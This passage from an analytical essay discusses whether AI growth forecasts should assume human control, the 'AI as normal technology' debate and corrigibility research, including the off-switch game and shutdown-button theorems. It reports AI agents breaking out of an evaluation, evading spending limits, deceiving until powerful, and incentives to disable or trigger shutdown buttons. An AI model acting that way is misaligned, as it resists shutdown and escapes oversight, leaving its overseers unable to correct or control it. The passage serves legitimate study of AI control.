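Forecasters can also argue that they have already counted the ordinary failures, because firms adopt what works. Wynne and Derr report that most surveys find between 10 and 50 percent of firms using AI. If managers are holding back because agents ignore instructions, those figures already reflect it. A forecast that starts from actual adoption therefore includes the cost of unreliable AI and doesn't need to add it separately.

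This is a fair point about failures that managers notice and pay for, but it does not cover harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. It also does not apply to Sytsma's model, in which every agent that the hardware can run is put to work and no manager rejects one as too unreliable. Sytsma also assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, although he accepts that today's systems may be less productive.

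### When GDP stops being useful

An economist can reasonably say that extinction belongs in some other kind of study, because GDP per person has no meaning if there are no people. This reason applies only to losses of control that end in extinction, as four of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced did. In the other eight, there would still be people who produced things, bought things and suffered the losses.

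GDP might keep rising even after people had lost control of AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers this possibility in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. Economists have always treated consumption as something people do, but Kulveit argues that if AI systems came to own capital and spend money on their own goals, their spending should probably count too. If agents ran most factories and used the output to build more factories, against the wishes of the people living nearby, the statistics would show a boom. In his own forecast, Sytsma counts everything the agents produce as a benefit to people, but he says this may be wrong if the returns go mainly to the AI systems. The fast growth he predicts could therefore happen even if nobody controlled the agents,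 and no one would notice the loss of control from the GDP figures alone.

### Assuming a technology in order to study it

Sytsma's division of labour between economists and computer scientists is normal practice. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a conference they organised in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Brynjolfsson asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. He suggested picturing millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every field and think 10 to 100 times faster. Each contributor was to work out what this would mean for one area of economics.

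Restrepo (2025) studies wages and growth, assuming that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. Wages then move towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. If he had first had to establish whether anyone could build or control such machines, he would never have reached the analysis of wages.

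The organisers gave existential risk its own chapter, in which the economist Chad Jones works out how much society should spend on reducing it. Brynjolfsson asked contributors to assume only that AI was capable, but those who calculate who will earn what usually also have to assume that people still own the machines and decide what they do. That assumption is easy to make without noticing, because it was true of every earlier machine.

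### Losing the condition

A conditional forecast is useful as long as its readers remember the condition. Kulveit accepts narrow models whose builders clearly mark their assumptions, but he objects when blog posts, tweets and passing references spread the conclusions much further "without the hedging". His complaint is general, and he doesn't trace any particular number that was repeated without its condition.

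Just above the key findings in his summary, Sytsma says that Agent World assumes safe and aligned AI, which is unproven. The first finding is that Agent World's annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average. Someone writing a briefing note could easily quote that finding accurately but leave out the assumption.

Governments have a further reason to leave out the condition that people keep control of AI. As AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out, they have to write budgets and set pensions now, and each decision is an implicit bet on one forecast or another. A finance ministry can't pass a budget that applies only if the condition holds, so it has to choose a single growth rate.

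Authors and critics also disagree about how many conditions a forecast should list. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once AI can replace labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. The paper openly presents this as what follows from a premise, and makes no claim about when such AI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Dos Capital* that the key assumptions in economic arguments of this kind are often "unstated and even unrealized". Kulveit agrees. In the discussion below his essay, he gives his personal estimate of the chance that the central assumptions hold, which is about one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel and one in a thousand for Acemoglu.

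A calculation in the essay shows how he might arrive at such low numbers. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 percent of cases (0.6 to the tenth power). But this treats the assumptions as independent. Suppose a forecast needs AI to stay obedient, courts to keep enforcing property rights and governments to keep collecting taxes. Obedient AI would make the other two much more likely, so all three are more likely to hold together than multiplication suggests. One reader objected that Kulveit's criticisms don't undermine models that predict explosive growth, since output could explode whether or not AI systems were consumers. That seems right if the forecast is only about output, but it would not reassure someone who had read the forecast as a promise of higher living standards.

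### Whether growth and control are separate questions

Even a reader who remembers that the forecast assumes human control may get the wrong number from it. Sytsma's approach works well if people are equally likely to keep control however capable the agents turn out to be, but there are good reasons to doubt this. In his model, growth depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, how much a country invests in hardware and how good the agents are at research. High values for these also make supervision harder. By 2045, many of his runs have between millions and billions of agents, far too many for people to watch, doing research that people may no longer be able to follow. Sytsma cites an earlier paper by Jones, who argues that if AI can in effect replicate itself, explosive growth and loss of human control both become real possibilities.

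Suppose, for example, that agents will be either moderately capable, in which case the economy grows by 4 percent a year, or extremely capable, in which case it grows by 8 percent. If the two are equally likely, a forecaster who ignores control expects 6 percent. Now suppose that people would keep control of moderately capable agents nine times out of ten, but of extremely capable ones only three times out of ten. Of the futures in which people keep control, three-quarters have moderately capable agents, and average growth across them all is 5 percent. A forecast of "6 percent, if we keep control" is therefore a full point too high, because people are most likely to lose control in the futures with the fastest growth.

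Sytsma draws his agents' abilities from the same ranges throughout and does not consider whether people could control the most capable agents. His mean of 5.8 percent may therefore be too high, even under his own assumptions. The median of 4.6 percent is probably a safer estimate because it depends less on the extreme runs.

One reason forecasters could give for leaving out loss of control is that fast growth would be a sign that control was working. Agents that ignore instructions make bad workers, so an economy full of them would not grow by 8 percent. This is plausible if agents fail early and visibly, but less so if they work well for years before doing something their owners cannot stop, because the growth would come before the loss of control.

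Forecasters can also argue that nobody knows how strong the link is. Sytsma holds many relationships in his model fixed for this reason. He says that letting them change as AI develops would mean "trading empirical grounding for speculative complexity". The nine-in-ten and three-in-ten figures in the example above are invented, and a forecaster who put such numbers into a published model would have to defend them. But leaving the link out sets its strength to zero, and Sytsma has no better evidence for zero than for any other value.

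The best reply is that Sytsma supposes somebody has solved the control problem for agents of every ability, and asks how fast the economy would grow then, rather than how fast it grows in those futures where people happen to keep control. If that is his question, 6 percent is the right answer in the example, and 5.8 percent is a fair average of his runs. The figure then measures what a complete solution to the control problem would be worth, which is useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on finding one. A finance minister who wants to know what growth to expect needs a figure that gives less weight to the runs where billions of agents do the research.

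## The view that ordinary institutions will keep AI under control

Forecasters could safely leave out loss of control if firms, courts and regulators would prevent it through their ordinary work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think ordinary institutions can do this. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and have since defended and adjusted it.

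"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and expects it to change most kinds of work, though over decades. "Normal" here means that people should treat AI as a tool and can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The paper presents this as the median outcome, gives no probabilities, and leaves military AI out of the argument.

### Capability and power

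Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about control pay too much attention to how intelligent AI will become. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their account, more capable AI systems may gain more power, and more powerful systems may then escape control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, usually doubt that anyone can stop more capable systems from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system will at least pursue the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may rise indefinitely, but they want to limit how much power each system gets.

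Suppose the bakery's flour-ordering agent can spend $500 a week, and only with three suppliers. The owner then replaces it with a model that is far better at programming, bargaining and planning. The new agent is more capable but has no more power, because it can still spend only $500 a week with the same three suppliers.

This works only if the agent can't use its abilities to get more power, such as by breaking into the bank's software or talking the owner into lifting the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. The bank can defend itself with tools as good as the agent's and can inspect its own systems more closely than an intruder can. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, and they say control is much easier if this is true.

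### Limits engineers already use

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control dwell on two extremes. One is to align the model and let it make the safety decisions. The other is to have a person approve every action. They think that either the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny or the system will lose out to a cheaper, less safe competitor.

They list many methods in between, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering. The rule of least privilege, from computer security, gives a system access only to what its task requires. The bakery's agent can see the flour stock but not the payroll. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it passes a set limit, such as an order for ten times the usual amount. American stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Engineers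 can also make actions reversible, for example by giving the owner a day to cancel any order. They can have a simpler and more reliable AI system check what a more capable one proposes. Auditors can test a system before a firm starts using it and at intervals afterwards.

None of these methods requires the agent to share the owner's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But most of these methods were designed for software that does not look for ways around them. A spending limit, for example, reliably stops a faulty program but may not stop an agent that sets up a second account.

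### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to have time to find faults in AI systems before giving them much power. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building a product with it, getting people to adopt the product, and changing whole organisations to use it well. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it showed up clearly in productivity figures, because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

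Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor no longer needed the warning.

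Widespread use can also be shallow. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their 2025 guide that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models came out.

Slow adoption helps with control because people can see how a system behaves in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", which developers can address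 by testing and by using AI to detect it.

### Control as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They point out that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, while factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring machines, checking quality and responding to breakdowns. Besides driving, lorry drivers already inspect the vehicle, secure the load and keep food at the right temperature, and much of this will be harder to automate than motorway driving. People will also have to specify what they want from AI. When a firm outsources software, specifying what it wants is a surprisingly large part of the work.

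This prediction suits the forecasters because they can subtract the wages of the people who control AI from the saving on each task, as with the bakery owner's checking. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of a 6.8 percent gain over ten years assumes that AI saves 40 percent on each task and that firms use it on half of the exposed tasks. If controlling the AI uses up a quarter of the saving, leaving 30 percent, the gain drops to 5.1 percent. If caution and regulation also limit firms to using AI on 30 percent of the exposed tasks, the gain drops to about 3.1 percent. These adjustments are invented, but they show that the cost of ordinary control slows growth without reversing it. A forecaster who accepts this view doesn't need a separate term for catastrophe.

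Narayanan and Kapoor would object to such a term. They argue that, without past cases or a precise model, nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but more research could tell us. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison doesn't quite support leaving the risk out, because anyone planning for 2032 had good reason to take the 2 percent seriously before the new measurements arrived.

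Forecasters should also be careful about which part of the argument they borrow. According to the 2025 guide, the economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), recounts that he agreed AI would affect jobs slowly but thought it dangerous enough to justify banning some products.

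### Who pays when control fails

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". For example, a firm whose agent orders the wrong parts loses money, so it has a strong reason to fix the agent or switch it off.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and its owner planned to close it in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though four companies, including Tesla, are not many to judge by. Regulators could also take away a company's licence, so the outcomes weren't due to the market alone.

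Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media companies probably neglected safety, and that neither the market nor regulators corrected them. Researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have done, whereas it is usually clear after a car crash whose product failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

The incentive to control AI is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a firm can save $1 million a year by letting an agent maintain its computers. The agent has a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into another company and doing $30 million of damage. Monitoring would cost $300,000 a year and cut that chance to 1 percent.

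| What the firm has to pay for | Average yearly gain without monitoring | Average yearly gain with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None of the damage | $1.00 million | $0.70 million |
| All of the damage | −$0.50 million | $0.40 million |
| Damage up to $5 million, which is all the firm owns | $0.75 million | $0.65 million |

The firm pays for the monitoring if it has full liability, but not if it has none. But even a fully liable firm does better without monitoring if it owns only $5 million, because a court can't collect the other $25 million. A government could fix this by requiring the firm to insure against the full $30 million. The insurer would charge about $1.5 million a year without monitoring and $0.3 million with it, plus its own costs, so the firm would choose to monitor.

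To set those premiums, the insurer needs to know the 5 percent and 1 percent figures. It can build a record of small, frequent failures, as car insurers do, but not of rare disasters.

Liability works only if somebody can prove what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that causes are often hard to establish and the law on AI is often unclear. After the July break-in, the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. Liability would also fail after a disaster that left no working courts to award damages.

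Narayanan and Kapoor usually propose regulation to deal with harm to outsiders. American garment, meatpacking and steamboat companies once competed by cutting safety, and stopped when the law made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect countries to be willing to regulate to prevent accidents, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby, as with nuclear power. This argument is less convincing for agents connected to the internet, which can do damage abroad as easily as at home.

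They also oppose drastic laws that rest on predictions about superintelligence, such as those banning companies from releasing the most capable models openly. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their objection doesn't extend to laws against harm that AI is already doing.

### Tool or agent

Many AI researchers also think of AI as a tool that people can control, but many do not. Field (2025) asked what separates the two groups in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published research on machine learning or worked in the area, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

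Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He had drawn the statements from interviews in which other AI researchers responded to arguments about risk. The table gives average scores for five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
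| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

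People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, a pattern Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool. Belief in self-preservation drives was correlated with concern about catastrophe, which he calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. He identified these groups from correlations between answers, so many respondents may fit neither. The 77 percent who thought researchers should worry must include many who don't regard AI as uncontrollable.

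He also tested how well respondents knew certain technical terms. Almost everyone knew logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58 percent had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name. That term refers to ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

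Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. It is just as plausible that the causation runs the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This counts somewhat against his explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit his explanation either, since they discuss deceptive AI and other standard worries in detail and still think that people can keep control.

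The sample is also weak. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. The survey shows that some experts hold each view, but it can't show how common either view is.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses Field's two groups to help explain why experts' estimates of p(doom) run from zero to almost 100 percent. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent give much higher estimates than those who see it as a controllable tool. A productivity forecast that takes control for granted assumes the controllable-tool view.

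### Faster progress and self-improving AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that if AI advances as much as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI resembles earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities have advanced. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues, criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. They don't think such progress refutes them, because they predicted slow effects, not slow progress. In an interview with the political scientist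 Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan again said that AI would transform the economy over decades. Their position is consistent, but it means no new model could count as evidence against it. That evidence would have to come from how quickly organisations adopt AI for risky work, which they name as something to watch.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known disagreement is with *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before their essay in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, wrote a long reply. He thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it.

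They replied in their 2025 guide that an AI system can't remove the main limits on its power by redesigning itself, because those limits lie outside it. A better design doesn't give a system permission to run a hospital, and it doesn't make a drug trial go faster. They also thought that researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. *At a glance*, their list of essays, includes early evidence they reported in August 2026 that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

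Alexander also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already close to the limit at forecasting. He argued that human brains evolved for life on the savannah, so there is no reason to expect them to be as good as possible at predicting elections. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends much more on tools and training than on biology, so better AI also makes people better forecasters. This doesn't settle whether the person adds anything once the AI is good enough. They acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it.

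The two sides have since debated several times and worked on a joint statement of what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position makes sense, and expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. A forecaster who adopts their view and adds a small allowance for error would therefore be unprepared if the view turned out to be wrong.

### Access before trust

Some critics doubt that firms will require AI to prove reliable before they trust it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what human brains would then have left to do. A chief executive who approves plans he can't judge is only a rubber stamp, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

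Narayanan and Kapoor think that such fears often rest on misleading statistics. Most American doctors use AI, for example, but that includes using it to type up notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing over their decisions. This is good evidence about medicine, but few other industries have so many safeguards. For example, programmers who give an agent access to a company's live database usually aren't bound by a professional code.

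An agent that breaks out also doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their reply to Thompson that a human attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt the technology. The same must be true of an AI agent that behaves like an attacker, so slow adoption protects much less against loss of control than against sudden unemployment.

The thesis is weakest on what happens inside AI companies. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Brangham and Norris reported in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and that Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. No customer or regulator had a chance to put those agents through a trial period.

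Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gives an explanation closer to the normal-technology view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the break-in and that talk of machine autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes its title from sociologists' term for failures that complex systems make almost inevitable. Ordinary technologies also have disasters, so treating AI as an ordinary technology doesn't make it safe.

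Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree that known methods would have prevented the July break-in, and want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. But they now write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem", and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They call for research into better methods, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They remain "cautiously optimistic", which is much less confident than their remark a year earlier that control didn't seem particularly hard.

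Much therefore depends on whether companies and governments make that investment. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their reply to Thompson that the American government had done little to prepare for harm from AI, and had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing requirements.

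## The view that AI can be designed to accept correction

Spending limits and circuit breakers restrict an AI system from outside. Some researchers would rather design the system to accept correction, even when it could get around the restrictions. They treat control as an engineering problem, in which people propose a design, find where it fails and try a better one.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

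Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who called the July break-in a significant loss of control, thinks the problem begins with machines designed to treat their objective as certainly correct. Such a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its objective is, because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell proposes building machines that try to give people what they want but are unsure what that is, so they treat human behaviour as evidence of it. Suppose the bakery's agent is about to order 50 sacks of rye flour and the owner reaches for the off switch. If the agent's fixed objective is to place the order, she is an obstacle. But if its objective is to do what she wants, her reaching for the switch is a sign that the order is a mistake, and stopping is the best way to serve her.

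In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and three co-authors turned this idea into a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action without knowing how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

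Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the average result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If it defers to a human who never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is better by 2, the average damage that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human never errs, a robot that wants what she wants can't do better than to defer. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting or switching itself off.

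People do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e

Deferring to her is worth more than ignoring her, which is worth 7, only if her error rate e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 3.5.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is.

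| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A system that trusts its own judgement more than ours has less reason to defer. If it is completely certain what to do, it gains nothing by asking a person who is always right, and expects to do worse by asking one who makes mistakes. Sometimes it would be right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the system's calculation is the same whether or not its confidence is justified, so a badly mistaken system that is sure of itself will also ignore people.

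For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, the paper derives a formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The term r measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is what the robot learns from her choice. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

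Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot easier to correct but less able to pick good actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The game also leaves out the value of the human's time. In the example, asking is worthwhile only if that time is worth less than 2, and at 99 percent confidence only if it is worth less than 0.2. A firm would therefore have less and less reason to pay for approvals as its systems became more reliable.

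The result also depends on the robot having no source of information except the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. The robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds such private information and finds that giving the players more information can make the AI defer either more or less.

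### When the machine learns the wrong lesson

Carey's objection is more serious because it applies even if the human never errs. The off-switch result assumes that the robot interprets human behaviour correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers make a mistake in how the robot does this. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general theory of how a machine can infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

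In Carey's game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and gives advice. Nine times out of ten, the programmers have made no mistake and the system follows good advice. One time in ten, they have written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system counts the bad outcome as +54 and takes the risky action whatever the human says. It may infer her wishes correctly from her advice, but it puts them into the wrong formula.

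The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the human's payoff by 2.5 on average. With the best possible advice, the whole game is worth about −1 to the human. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty calculation also leads the system to carry on.

Carey then hard-codes the switch, so that the system shuts down on command regardless of what it calculates. The human can order the safe action and press the switch if the system does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average, because working systems yield 1 and faulty ones yield 0. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can, and the losses then return.

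The proof still holds despite the objection, but designers can rely on it in fewer situations. Uncertainty protects people when the system doesn't know what they want and has a sound method of learning it. An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't foresee, and the fault may be in that method. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small piece of software that engineers can verify, rather than on the system's whole model of what people want.

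### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already tried to design a system that would allow shutdown even if it had the wrong goals. *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds other systems. They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. If programmers told a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expected to correct it by complaining, the system might study which drugs satisfy people most and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

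They studied a simpler problem, a system with a shutdown button. It chooses actions by means of a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. They wanted a formula that would make the system

1. shut down when somebody presses the button,
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. not press the button itself or cause somebody else to,
4. build other systems only if those also obey the button, and
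5. otherwise do its job well.

The obvious design gives the system one score for doing its job and another for shutting down on command. Suppose the job earns 100 points, shutting down earns 20, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. The system's expected score is 92 if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it can disable the button at a loss of 5 points, so it disables the button. The programmers might raise the shutdown score to 150, but then the system does best by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown score close to 100 removes both incentives as long as interfering with the button loses enough points. The fewer points interference loses, the closer the shutdown score has to be to the job's value, which can change a great deal while the system works.

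Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had proposed. It keeps adjusting the system's score for shutting down to match the score the system expects if nobody presses the button. The system then shuts down on command and won't give up any of its score to change the chance of the button being pressed. But it also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't make any effort to ensure that the machinery also stops when the button is pressed. That would not be a full shutdown under the formal definition in *Human Control* (2023), which includes any other agents the system has created.

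The remedy also rewards the system for getting itself shut down after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing for tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected score without a press is 10. The formula gives the same 10 points for shutting down, so the system's overall expected score doubles even though the coin's odds haven't changed.

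"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper, tests several natural formulas for making an AI accept a shutdown button, and none meets all five of the paper's requirements. This does not prove that every formula must fail. The paper uses the button as a small model of correction in general, not as a device for engineers to fit to a real system.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, found that the difficulty does not depend on a particular formula. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The first theorem assumes that

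- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better result;
- it doesn't mind chances shifting between results it considers equally good;
- it predicts what it will do later and takes this into account now; and
- it cares about the results of interfering with the button and is indifferent to the interference itself.

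An agent that prefers one outcome to the other will therefore try to get the button pressed or stop people from pressing it, whichever leads to the outcome it prefers. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to the third, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. This is awkward for a firm that wants an agent to carry out a long project, because the agent needs to be patient.

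In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems show less than they seem to. He accepts five of the six assumptions for the sake of argument and concentrates on what an agent prefers once somebody asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. In the same way, an AI system might prefer to keep working unless somebody tells it to stop. He also points out that a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent about to cause one might have good reason to allow shutdown. But just as a dog that obeys when asked may learn to stay out of earshot, an AI system that obeys a request to stop may still try to prevent the request.

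### Incomplete preferences

Designers who want to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone have to make it violate at least one assumption of Thornley's theorems. Thornley uses the theorems to work out where to look for a solution, and doesn't regard them as proof that the problem is impossible. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the second theorem's assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

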